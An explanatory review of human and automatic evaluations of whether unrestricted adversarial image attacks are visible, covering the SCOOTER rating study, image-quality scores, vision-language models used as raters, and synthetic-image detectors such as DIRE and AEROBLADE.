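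The p-value for the second test is 1.000 to three decimal places. This is strong evidence that the true gap is larger than the margin of 0.2, even though a p-value near 1 usually suggests no effect. The p-value here is the probability of a gap of 1.106 *or smaller* if the true gap were exactly 0.2, and nearly every possible result would be smaller. The probability of a gap of 1.106 *or larger* is therefore below 0.0005. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls the test in this reversed direction a minimum effect test.

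The p-value for the first test, 2 × 10⁻²³, indicates how strong the evidence is. A p-value that small means the observed gap is at least 9.9 standard errors above −0.2. Since the gap is 1.306 above −0.2, one standard error is at most 1.306/9.9, or about 0.13. The gap is therefore at least 6.8 standard errors above +0.2.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't always indicate that the difference exceeds the margin. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups of 15 people differ in mood by 0.32 points, and the researchers treat differences of up to 0.5 as negligible. The test against the nearer bound gives p = 0.33, so the true difference could easily lie on either side of that bound. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the groups would pass the test. Fazlija and colleagues report that all six of their tests against the upper bound "failed to reach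 significance" and take this to indicate a gap beyond the margin. Nonsignificance alone wouldn't indicate such a gap, but p-values this close to 1 do.

### Where the margin came from

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) advises researchers to set the bounds at the smallest difference that matters in practice. Fazlija and colleagues instead based theirs on how much average ratings fluctuate. From each of the first three experiments, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and computed each group's average rating of real photographs. In the SemAdv data, the overall average was 0.921 and the group averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, so no group was more than about 0.19 from the overall average.

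A margin of 0.2 therefore means roughly "no more than the variation between groups of raters", and is a poor guide to what a viewer would care about. It probably understates even that variation, because each group contained 50 of the same 61 to 74 people, and averages from such heavily overlapping groups differ less than those from fresh groups would. All six attacks would have failed clearly even with a margin of 0.8, including AdvPP, which had the smallest gap.

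### The ratings

The table also includes an attack called GA-DMI-FSA, which the researchers tested later in a seventh experiment.

| Attack | Success rate | Real photographs | Attacked images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.984 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.593 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.716 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.106 |
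| ACA | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.870 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | 0.487 | −0.518 | 1.006 |

No attack came near the margin. On average, people rated AdvPP's images about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", and NCF's closer to "definitely modified". If ratings follow a bell curve and the AdvPP ratings were as spread out as those in the six experiments combined, a random real photograph would get a higher rating than a random AdvPP image about 74% of the time. For cAdv, the figure would be about 96%. AdvPP's changes are visible on average, but many of its images must have passed as real.

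SemAdv, which does little more than change an image's hue, scored −1.063, better than both ACA and DiffAttack. Fazlija and colleagues had expected diffusion attacks to beat colour attacks, and newer methods to beat older ones. When the attacks are ranked by the size of the gap, SemAdv still beats DiffAttack but falls slightly behind ACA.

The gap is the better measure because people's ratings of the real photographs also changed. Those ratings averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the six experiments, but only 0.715 alongside ACA's images and 0.587 alongside AdvPP's. Each experiment used a different group of people, so some of the drop could be chance. More likely, garish fakes make real photographs easy to recognise, while subtle ones make people suspicious of every image. Raters also took longer over AdvPP and ACA, at about 8.3 seconds per image compared with 6 to 6.6 seconds for the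 other four, which fits this explanation.

SCOOTER also describes what made the images detectable. NCF often put strong colour over the whole picture, while cAdv left distinctive patches. DiffAttack made some textures unnaturally smooth and damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed things in the background. ACA effectively produced new pictures, often with an abstract-looking main object and little background detail.

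The most successful attack, NCF, was also the most visible. Across all seven attacks, those that succeeded more often tended to be easier to see, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between success rate and gap. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the model does not correlate with imperceptibility, but these results suggest a negative correlation. The evidence is weak because there are only seven attacks and they differ in almost every way. There are also exceptions, such as ACA, which succeeded more often than cAdv and was much harder to spot.

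### The seventh attack

The six main attacks could all use the victim's internal calculations. For the seventh experiment, Fazlija and colleagues chose GA-DMI-FSA, which has no access to the victim. It makes its images against a group of other classifiers and stops at the smallest change that also fools a second group held back for checking. It is related to the method that won the 2021 ImageNet contest. The winning version did cap pixel changes, at a level that varied from image to image.

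Only 108 of the 2,966 attempts fooled the robust ResNet-50. Fifty people rated those images at −0.518 on average, almost exactly AdvPP's score. The gap of 1.006 was the smallest of the seven. The p-value against the upper bound was 0.99985, so the reversed test gives p = 0.00015, which is again strong evidence that the gap is above 0.2.

GA-DMI-FSA could not have passed this test even if people had given both sets the same average rating. Its two p-values correspond to t_L of about 5.8 and t_U of about 3.9. These always differ by 0.4/SE, so the standard error must be about 0.2. To pass, an attack's 90% confidence interval has to fit between −0.2 and +0.2, a range of 0.4, but an interval with this standard error is about 0.7 wide. The failure is still informative because the average ratings were so far apart. But the standard sample of 50 raters may be too small to certify an imperceptible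 attack, particularly one with few successful images.

### Did the robust victim make the attacks look worse?

The images from NCF and cAdv are more garish than the samples in the papers that introduced them. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the earlier teams may have picked flattering examples, or that the robust victim model may have required stronger changes than the ordinary classifiers in those papers.

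A robust victim could make images look worse in two ways. An attack that runs until it fools the victim will change the image more. An attack with a fixed number of steps can't keep going, but its few successes may be the images it happened to change most. The choice of photographs adds to both effects, because the victim was especially confident about them, which probably made them hard to attack.

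Rating only successful images is reasonable, because the others aren't adversarial examples, but it means that the attacks were judged on very different selections of photographs. This could matter a lot for AdvPP, whose raters saw only the 8.1% of images that worked. It explains much less about NCF, which fooled the victim model 92.2% of the time at the settings from its original paper, so hardly any of its images were left out. The victim's adversarial training, which protects against small pixel changes, seems to have given it little protection against recolouring.

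The results for cAdv show how much a study's conditions can matter. In the paired test by Bhattad and colleagues, workers did little better than guessing, but SCOOTER's participants rated cAdv images close to "definitely modified". The two studies used different victim models, viewing times and instructions, and neither can show which of these differences mattered most.

The direct test would be to run the six attacks on an ordinary classifier and have people rate the results. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that this would require about $293 per attack in payments to participants, plus 124 hours of computing for ACA alone. As an indirect check, they gave the existing images to four ordinary classifiers, counted how many each image fooled, and correlated this count with the image's average human rating. The correlations ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv, and the researchers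 conclude that the visibility of the changes is "not victim-specific".

That conclusion goes too far. Every image in the analysis came from an attack on the robust model, so the correlations can't show what images would look like if made against a model that is easier to fool. Weak correlations were also likely even if the underlying relationship was strong. NCF's images had fewer than two ratings each on average, which makes the individual scores very noisy. For SemAdv, 92% of the images fooled none of the four classifiers, so the number of classifiers fooled varies little. DiffAttack's correlation is small but probably real, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to −0.10, so its images that fooled more classifiers looked slightly more modified.

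The four classifiers are more useful for checking whether the attacks exploited something peculiar to the robust model. Standard ResNet-50 classified 98.9% of the original photographs correctly, but only 52.6% of DiffAttack's images and 26.6% of ACA's. So at least these two attacks produced images that other classifiers also misclassify.

### Viewers who knew what to look for

The study's Prolific listing included the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" The instructions showed examples of filters, noise, unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges, and told participants to rate such images as modified. A leaderboard rewarded correct answers. The examples came close to describing some of the attacks, since three of the six change colours and AdvPP sharpens edges.

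SCOOTER therefore measures whether alert and motivated people can find the changes. That is a fair test of a claim that people *cannot* see them, but a poor guide to whether somebody scrolling past a picture, or a moderator checking hundreds an hour, would notice anything. The test was lenient on the attacks in one respect, because participants judged each image alone. An ACA picture would presumably be much easier to identify as altered if shown beside its original.

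Some of the gap may also come from differences unrelated to fooling a classifier. DiffAttack's images were 224 pixels square and AdvPP's were 256, while the real photographs mostly kept their original dimensions. If participants saw the attack images at those sizes, or enlarged to match the photographs, they could have identified some by their shape or blur. The real photographs were also chosen at random from the whole set, rather than being the originals of the successful attacks. If the photographs that are easiest to attack already look a little odd, part of the gap would come from the choice of photographs rather than from the attack.

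The study also had no control in which people rated photographs that had gone through each diffusion model without any attack. This matters most for ACA, which redraws nearly everything.

The photographs all came from one collection of old and often low-quality pictures, so the results may not carry over to sharp modern images or to faces. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. This probably matters less, because the overall result held when Fazlija and colleagues compared ratings by age, sex and time of day.

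### What is left of the claims of invisibility

The papers that introduced these attacks gave very different evidence for how their images looked. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the cAdv and AdvPP papers used human raters, the ACA paper relied on automatic scores, and the SemAdv paper neglected image quality altogether. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues call their changes "human-insensitive" and describe the difference from the original in one example as "almost indistinguishable". They also call the images from several earlier attacks, including NCF, "well imperceptible".

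Such claims don't hold as general descriptions of these attacks. At the settings their developers recommended, all six produced images that attentive people rated as clearly more modified than real photographs, and the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. The objections about the victim model and the instructions could plausibly explain part of a gap that size, but they don't easily explain NCF's result.

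Some narrower claims could still be true. Chen and colleagues say DiffAttack is harder to notice than earlier unrestricted attacks, and its gap is smaller than NCF's, although SemAdv's is smaller still. They also say it avoids the visible noise of pixel attacks, which SCOOTER didn't test because none of the six was a pixel attack. Nobody in the study rated images made against an ordinary classifier, so DiffAttack or AdvPP might still be hard to see when the victim model is easy to fool.

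## Where automatic scores disagree with people and with each other

People in the SCOOTER study rated AdvPP's images as the most convincing of the six main attacks and NCF's as the least. Fazlija and colleagues also computed eight automatic scores on the same images, and NCF ranked first overall, although it often floods a picture with one strong colour. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it probably comes from how many images each score was computed from.

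### A ranking in reverse

The team used software that Stein and colleagues released with *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) and took features from DINOv2 instead of Inception. The Fréchet distance uses the FID formula, and the kernel distance works like KID. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the features onto many random lines and measures how far the points in one set would have to move along each line to match those in the other.

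Four more scores use neighbourhoods, which are spheres around each image in feature space that reach its fifth-nearest neighbour. Precision and recall work as before. Density is the average number of photographs' neighbourhoods that an attacked image falls into, divided by five. Coverage is the share of photographs with at least one attacked image in their neighbourhood. The last score, TOPIQ, is a full-reference score for single images. Its network uses the picture's content to determine which distortions matter.

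The table ranks the attacks from most to least convincing by the average human rating of their images. The last column, which is not in the study but is calculated from its published figures, gives Spearman's rank correlation with the human order, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an attack's two ranks and n is the number of attacks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse. For the kernel distance, the squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43.

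| | AdvPP | SemAdv | ACA | DiffAttack | cAdv | NCF | ρ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating ↑ | −0.52 | −1.06 | −1.16 | −1.39 | −1.67 | −1.69 | – |
| Successful images (approx.) | 241 | 422 | 1,270 | 1,341 | 914 | 2,735 | −0.83 |
| Fréchet distance ↓ | 1,865 | 1,329 | 793 | 696 | 548 | 147 | −1.00 |
| Kernel distance ↓ | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.235 | 0.408 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.43 |
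| Sliced Wasserstein ↓ | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.261 | 0.341 | 0.168 | 0.158 | 0.29 |
| TOPIQ ↑ | 0.359 | 0.458 | 0.278 | 0.391 | 0.299 | 0.346 | 0.37 |
| Precision ↑ | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.999 | −0.83 |
| Recall ↑ | 0.813 | 0.843 | 0.671 | 0.741 | 0.913 | 0.996 | −0.54 |
| Density ↑ | 1.394 | 1.071 | 2.177 | 6.331 | 1.236 | 1.261 | 0.03 |
| Coverage ↑ | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.998 | −0.71 |
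| Borda total ↑ | 17 | 21 | 11 | 21 | 19 | 31 | −0.55 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order from people. The Borda total adds up points from all eight scores, with five points for first place on a score, four for second, and so on down to zero. NCF gets 31 of 40 possible points, and 20 of those come from the Fréchet distance, precision, recall and coverage. AdvPP gets only four points from the same four scores. If the total included only the kernel distance, the sliced Wasserstein distance and TOPIQ, SemAdv would lead with 15 points, followed by AdvPP with 10 and NCF with 9.

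Fazlija and colleagues call NCF's low Fréchet inception distance (FID) "especially alarming" because researchers often use FID as their main measure of realism. They conclude that automatic scores can't replace human ratings. That conclusion is sound, but the FID scores are weak evidence for it.

### How much comes from the number of images?

Each attack's scores cover only the images that fooled the victim model, so NCF's scores are based on about eleven times as many images as AdvPP's. The team used every available image and mentions no correction for sample size. Small samples inflate Fréchet distances roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of images, as Chong and Forsyth showed for FID. Across the six attacks, the Pearson correlation between the Fréchet distance and 1/N is 0.95.

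The attacks that people found most convincing also tended to succeed least often, so they produced the fewest images. Even a score that depended only on the number of images would therefore rank the attacks in nearly the reverse of the human order.

Sample size could have a large effect on the Fréchet distances of SemAdv and NCF. SemAdv has 422 images and NCF has 2,735. SemAdv is closer to the real photographs by kernel distance, at 0.041 compared with 0.067, but its Fréchet distance is nine times as large as NCF's. Sample size shouldn't systematically shift the kernel distance if the team used its unbiased estimator. The two distances measure different things, though, so they could disagree for other reasons.

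*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed example in which even estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. Chong and Forsyth's correction can't help here because even NCF has too few images. A simpler check would be to draw 241 images at random from each attack's set, compute the distance, and repeat many times. The bias could still differ between attacks, but this would remove the largest imbalance.

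Scoring the untouched originals of each attack's successful images would also help. AdvPP's 241 images can cover at most 241 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the full set of photographs covers nearly all, so even the originals would be some distance from the full set. This difference would affect the kernel distance too.

cAdv scores better on image quality than the diffusion attacks ACA and DiffAttack, although people rated its images as much more obviously modified. Sample size can't explain the better score, because cAdv has fewer images than either attack, which should make its Fréchet distance larger, but its distance is smaller. The kernel and sliced Wasserstein distances also favour cAdv by a wide margin. A likely reason for the disagreement with people is that DINOv2 is trained to give similar features to randomly recoloured versions of a picture. This makes it good at recognising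 objects under odd lighting but poor at detecting unnatural colours, such as a purple dog.

Six attacks are too few to rank the scores firmly. With six items, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89, positive or negative, to be significant at the 5% level, and the kernel distance reaches only 0.43. Some correlations also change sharply if the attacks are ordered by the gap in ratings between real and attacked images, instead of by the attacked images' ratings alone. This swaps only ACA and SemAdv but lowers the kernel distance's correlation to 0.20 and TOPIQ's to 0.09. The Fréchet distance's correlation stays strongly negative, at −0.94.

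### Coverage figures that don't add up

Fazlija and colleagues state that they used all the real and attacked images for the neighbourhood scores, but two of their coverage figures are impossible with 2,966 photographs. AdvPP's density of 1.394 means that its 241 images each fall into about seven photographs' neighbourhoods on average. That makes 1,680 placements in total, so the images could cover at most 57% of the 2,966 neighbourhoods. The published coverage is 98.3%. The same calculation gives SemAdv a maximum of 76%, but its published coverage is 96.9%.

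The most likely explanation is that the software compared each attack's images with an equal number of randomly chosen photographs. This would also explain why precision follows the number of images exactly. An attacked image usually lies close to its own original, so it counts as realistic if that original is in the sample. A random sample of 2,735 photographs would contain about 92% of NCF's originals, while a sample of 241 would contain only about 8% of AdvPP's. NCF would then get higher precision than AdvPP because it succeeded more often, regardless of how its images looked.

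DiffAttack's density of 6.331 is also odd, because it means that an average DiffAttack image falls into about 32 photographs' neighbourhoods, when five would be normal. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion) shows that feature spaces like these have "hubness", in which a few points are among the nearest neighbours of many others. This distorts scores based on neighbours. If DiffAttack's smoothing moves images towards such hubs, its density would rise without any gain in realism.

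### Picture by picture

For each attack, Fazlija and colleagues also calculated 15 full-reference scores for every rated image and correlated each score with the images' average human ratings. Positive values in the table mean that images with better scores also tended to look more real to people. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the study's counts.

| Attack | Ratings per image | TOPIQ | Best of the 15 scores | Worst of the 15 scores |
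|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | 0.459 | TOPIQ | SSIM, 0.071 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.267 | TOPIQ | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.135 | TOPIQ | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.127 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.097 | TOPIQ | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | −0.057 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, −0.087 |

TOPIQ is the most consistent score, with the best correlation for four of the six attacks, but only its result for SemAdv is of much use. SemAdv makes a simple change of colour, so a larger shift probably makes a picture look stranger to people and also moves it further from the original. SSIM does worst on SemAdv, and it also barely changed when ColorFool recoloured images.

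The correlations partly reflect noise in the human ratings. If 30% of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between images and the rest from the raters, even a perfect automatic score could reach a correlation of only about 0.65 for NCF, which has fewer than two ratings per image. For AdvPP, which has more than ten, it could reach about 0.90. NCF's low correlations therefore show little about the automatic scores, but rating noise can't explain why TOPIQ reaches only 0.097 on AdvPP.

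TOPIQ is also unreliable for comparing attacks. AdvPP, the most convincing attack, averages 0.359, and NCF, the least convincing, averages 0.346. DiffAttack scores better than AdvPP, at 0.391, although people found DiffAttack much easier to spot.

### Ratings of painted cars

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide a second set of human ratings. They studied patterns that an attacker paints on a car so that a recognition system misreads it. These attacks alter objects rather than photographs, but showing that the result looks natural is just as hard. Of 48 papers on physical attacks in their survey, 20 claimed that the attack was natural or stealthy, and 11 of those included no experiment to support the claim.

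The team used a driving simulator to render seven versions of a car, one clean, one with ordinary decorative paint and five with adversarial attacks. They showed each version under 384 combinations of background, lighting, angle and distance, which made 2,688 images. The 126 participants viewed images for 2.5 seconds each while a device tracked their gaze, then rated the naturalness of each image from 1 to 5. Each image received at least ten ratings. The clean car averaged 3.93. As in SCOOTER, no attack came close to the clean version, and the most natural one, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77.

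The table shows how well several scores matched these ratings, measured by the same rank correlation as before. DPA, the team's score, is trained on both the ratings and the gaze data. The last column shows results on 504 photographs of real cars, with the learned scores trained only on simulated cars.

| Score | As released | Trained on the car ratings | Photographs of real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
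| SSIM | 0.457 | – | 0.359 |
| PSNR | 0.356 | – | 0.316 |
| LPIPS | 0.106 | 0.099 | −0.266 |
| BRISQUE | 0.103 | 0.475 | 0.026 |
| HyperIQA | 0.164 | 0.725 | 0.395 |
| MANIQA | 0.274 | 0.713 | 0.367 |
| DPA | – | 0.750 | 0.428 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that DPA beats SSIM, the best existing score, by 64%. Most of that lead comes from the training data. HyperIQA's correlation more than quadruples after training on the car ratings, and DPA then beats HyperIQA by only about 3%.

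All the learned scores do much worse on real cars. This may be partly because several of them relied on different parts of the image than people did. Li and colleagues compared the areas that influenced each network most with the areas where people had looked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, HyperIQA scored 0.20 and DPA 0.72. Lighting, angle and distance also affected people's ratings, so a network can predict the ratings partly from the surroundings. Choosing better conditions improved an attack's naturalness by up to 35%. People found an attack called UPC more natural than AdvCam overall, but less natural from ten metres away.

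LPIPS correlates positively with human judgments on simulated cars and negatively on real cars, so it agrees with people on one set and disagrees on the other. It is unclear which set is which, because lower LPIPS means greater similarity and Li and colleagues don't specify whether they reversed its sign.

Fazlija and colleagues suggest using their public ratings to develop a score for adversarial images. The car results suggest that such a score could predict ratings of the same attacks quite well but might lose much of its accuracy on a new attack or a different kind of photograph.

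Existing scores sometimes rank methods in the same order as people do. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) compares three methods of altering a portrait so that face-swapping software fails on it. The 72 participants rated how noticeable the flaws were from 1 to 5, and gave the three methods a 4 or 5 in 34.5%, 61.1% and 74.1% of cases. CLIP-IQA, a no-reference score built on CLIP, ranks the methods in the same order, with scores of 0.54, 0.37 and 0.22. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, reverses the last two. With only three methods, a random order would match the participants' order one time in six.

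### Why scores and viewers disagree

One cause is averaging. Suppose an attack garbles a shop sign that fills 4% of a photograph and leaves the rest unchanged. If SSIM is 0.2 on the sign and 1 elsewhere, the picture scores 0.968. Light compression that lowers SSIM to 0.95 everywhere would score worse, although few people would notice it. DiffAttack often damages written text, so averaging probably affects its scores. Distances between sets of images also average across thousands of pictures.

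Full-reference scores also compare each image with its original, which SCOOTER's participants didn't have beside them. ACA has the worst average TOPIQ of the six attacks because it effectively makes a new picture, yet people found its images more convincing than those of DiffAttack, cAdv or NCF. NCF, by contrast, keeps the objects in place but can give the whole scene an impossible colour.

No-reference scores avoid the comparison, but many measure how attractive or technically clean a picture is rather than whether it is authentic. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (2026) describes a test in which AI models repeatedly edited underwater photographs, each time starting from the previous result. Noise increased in 76 of 80 such chains and the colours shifted considerably, but MUSIQ scores rose in most of them, so a rising score didn't mean that the photograph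 had stayed intact. The paper cautions that more noise and different colours don't prove that people would find the pictures worse, and some of the colour change was a correction the models had been asked to make.

Scores can also change sharply in response to alterations that barely matter to viewers. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports that rotation was among the changes that affected the FID of satellite images most, although a field seen from above looks just as real after a quarter turn. The same paper found that FID, KID, LPIPS and SSIM all responded to severe damage but could miss the fine details people use to judge realism.

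The underwater paper also shows how easily an attacker can exploit a learned score. The attack changed each pixel of an unprocessed photograph by at most 2 out of 255, in ten small steps chosen to raise the score. In all 150 scenes and for all five scores attacked, the altered photograph then scored higher than the enhanced version that people liked best, although the changes were too small to improve the picture noticeably.

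Some researchers respond by reporting more scores. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine because individual scores can disagree and attackers can manipulate them. Reporting more scores makes it harder to pick only the flattering results, but it doesn't help if several scores share a weakness. SCOOTER's Borda total combined eight scores and still ranked the most obvious attack first.

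### Vision-language models as raters

Another way to replace human raters is to use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, a prompt based on the instructions for their participants. It rated all 2,966 photographs and 6,924 attacked images one at a time, on a scale from −2 to +2. A rating counted as correct if it was above zero for a real photograph or below zero for an attacked image. The last two columns give the difference between the average ratings of real and attacked images.

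| Images | GPT-4o's average | Correct | Gap for GPT-4o | Gap for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 95.8% | – | – |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| SemAdv | −0.91 | 89.1% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| NCF | −1.50 | 94.7% | 3.31 | 2.72 |

GPT-4o's averages have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking, higher than any of the eight automatic scores, though the correlation is not statistically significant. GPT-4o missed most of AdvPP's images and many of ACA's. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that it can serve as a rough first check. Having GPT-4o rate every image from an attack that always succeeded would cost about $4.90, compared with $293 for a human study.

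GPT-4o looks more useful when judged by the gap between its ratings of real photographs and adversarial images than by the percentages. It rated AdvPP's images as real on average, but it rated actual photographs much higher, so the gap was slightly larger than in people's ratings. All six attacks would miss SCOOTER's margin of 0.2 by a long way on GPT-4o's ratings, as they did on people's. A large gap is therefore a reasonable warning that people will notice the changes. We don't know whether a small gap would mean that people can't see them, because every attack in the study was visible.

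Newer models are better at a related task, detecting AI-generated portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on 198 portraits, a mix of real photographs and AI-generated versions of them. An earlier study showed the same portraits to 1,667 adults, who were right 85% of the time overall and 88.5% of the time if they were in their twenties. The best of 14 models tested in June 2026 reached 87.1%. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%.

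Kim and colleagues also found that models can be heavily biased towards one answer, while people of all ages were nearly balanced. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 87% of all images AI-generated. Such a bias would make a simple count of flagged images unreliable, which is another reason to compare a model's ratings of attacked images with its ratings of real ones.

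The models' answers were also unstable. Each model saw four labelled examples, and on average about a quarter of its answers changed at least once across repeated runs with different examples. Some of those changes were ordinary variation between runs. Even GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 84.5% with one set of examples. The models' explanations were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. When a model described skin as too smooth, it usually answered "AI", so it was usually right about AI-generated portraits and usually wrong about real ones.

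A model that does well on portraits can still do poorly on other material. GPT-5.5 scored 87.1% in the portrait test, but *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that it detected at most 4.4% of AI-generated videos, because it labeled nearly everything real. Detection also varies by generator. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six models detected on average 80.6% of faces made with Flux.2 Pro, but only 50.4% of those made with Gemini 3.

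Using several models as judges may reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini judge whether photographs with AI-edited surroundings looked realistic. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the three, Gemini accepted the most real images (99.4%) and the fewest edited ones (43.8%). The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether Gemini was the best at spotting unrealistic images or just the strictest.

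None of these 2026 tests used images made to fool a classifier. Such images could pose an extra problem, because the attack might transfer to the network that a vision-language model uses to process pictures. A newer model might detect the AdvPP images that GPT-4o missed, but these studies didn't test this.

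## Do detectors of synthetic images flag them?

Most synthetic-image detectors look for faint statistical traces that generative models leave and people don't notice. Software could therefore easily flag an adversarial image that every human rater thinks is real, or miss one that looks crude. The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment that tested four such detectors against five attacks. Their performance ranged from worse than guessing to fairly good.

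### The traces that detectors use

Most image generators build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers. Each enlargement fills in new values between the old ones, which can make the relationship between neighbouring pixels slightly too regular. CNN-Detection, the oldest of the four detectors, is an ordinary classification network that learned such traces from photographs and images from a single GAN. It then also recognised images from other GANs. The paper that introduced it, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), concludes that these generators leave "detectable fingerprints". It also warns that a forger usually needs only one image and can pick whichever one passes.

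LGrad first passes the image through a pretrained network, adds up the outputs, and computes how much that sum would change if each pixel changed slightly (*Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images*, 2025). These values, called gradients, form a map the size of the image. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), the map contains little of the scene, so the generator's artifacts stand out. A second network then uses the map to classify the image as real or generated.

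Universal-Detector (UnivFD in many papers) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) describes two versions. One reduces the image to 768 CLIP features and checks whether its nearest neighbour in a stored collection is real or generated. The other trains a single layer on top of those features. Both leave CLIP unchanged, in the hope that a network never trained to spot fakes will not rely on the quirks of one generator.

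### How DIRE works

DIRE (Diffusion Reconstruction Error) is based on the idea that a diffusion model can reproduce generated images more accurately than photographs. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, test an image in four steps:

1. Turn the image into noise by running a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards. At each step, the network predicts the noise ε in the current image xₜ, and the update adds more of it:

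   xₜ₊₁/√αₜ₊₁ = xₜ/√αₜ + [√((1 − αₜ₊₁)/αₜ₊₁) − √((1 − αₜ)/αₜ)] ε(xₜ)

Here αₜ falls from nearly 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. The default is 20 steps. The detector then denoises the result with the same model to get a reconstruction, and takes the absolute difference between the original and the reconstruction at every pixel. It gives this map of differences to a classifier trained on the maps of real and generated images.

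Suppose a pixel has the value 0.40, α falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in one step, and the network predicts a noise value of 0.6. The update moves the pixel to 0.53. If the network predicts 0.6 again on the way back, the pixel returns to exactly 0.40. If it predicts 0.5, the pixel ends at about 0.445. The two predictions can differ because the network makes the second one from a noisier image. These errors build up over the 20 steps, and Wang, Bao and colleagues expect them to be larger for photographs, which lie outside the range of images that the model would produce.

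The DIRE team trained its classifier on images of bedrooms from one diffusion model, and it reached an average accuracy of 99.9% on bedrooms from eight such models. But in *AEROBLADE*, Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) traced this result to a difference in file formats. The DIRE team had saved the difference maps of photographs as JPEGs, which lose some detail, and those of generated images as lossless PNGs. When Ricker and colleagues converted the PNGs to JPEG, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 50%.

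They then took 1,000 maps that all came from generated images, saved half as JPEG, and labelled that half "real". The classifiers separated the two halves with at least 99.7% accuracy, in effect by detecting JPEG compression.

Ricker and colleagues' detector, AEROBLADE, also measures reconstruction error but adds no noise. Models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the image, and an autoencoder converts between the two. AEROBLADE uses the autoencoder to compress and decompress the image once, then computes the LPIPS distance between the input and the output. A small distance suggests a generated image. The method needs no training, and a user who doesn't know the generator can try several autoencoders and keep the smallest distance.

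At a threshold that flagged 5% of photographs, the detector AEROBLADE flagged between 96% and 99.9% of the images from each of seven generators. Its accuracy depends on using a suitable autoencoder. On images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its average precision was 0.99 with the matching autoencoder but only 0.72 with the one from Stable Diffusion 2. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5 if half the images were synthetic.

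### Four detectors on attacked photographs

In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran four synthetic-image detectors (CNN-Detection, LGrad, Universal-Detector and DIRE) on equal numbers of natural and attacked images from ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also tested three adversarial-input detectors. Of the five attacks, CDA, TTP and M3D use GANs, while DiffAttack and Diff-PGD use diffusion models.

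All five attacks altered real photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues limited the change to 4 out of 255 per pixel, except for unrestricted attacks, so the three GAN-based attacks probably produced photographs with a faint added pattern. DiffAttack is the clearest example of an unrestricted attack in the test.

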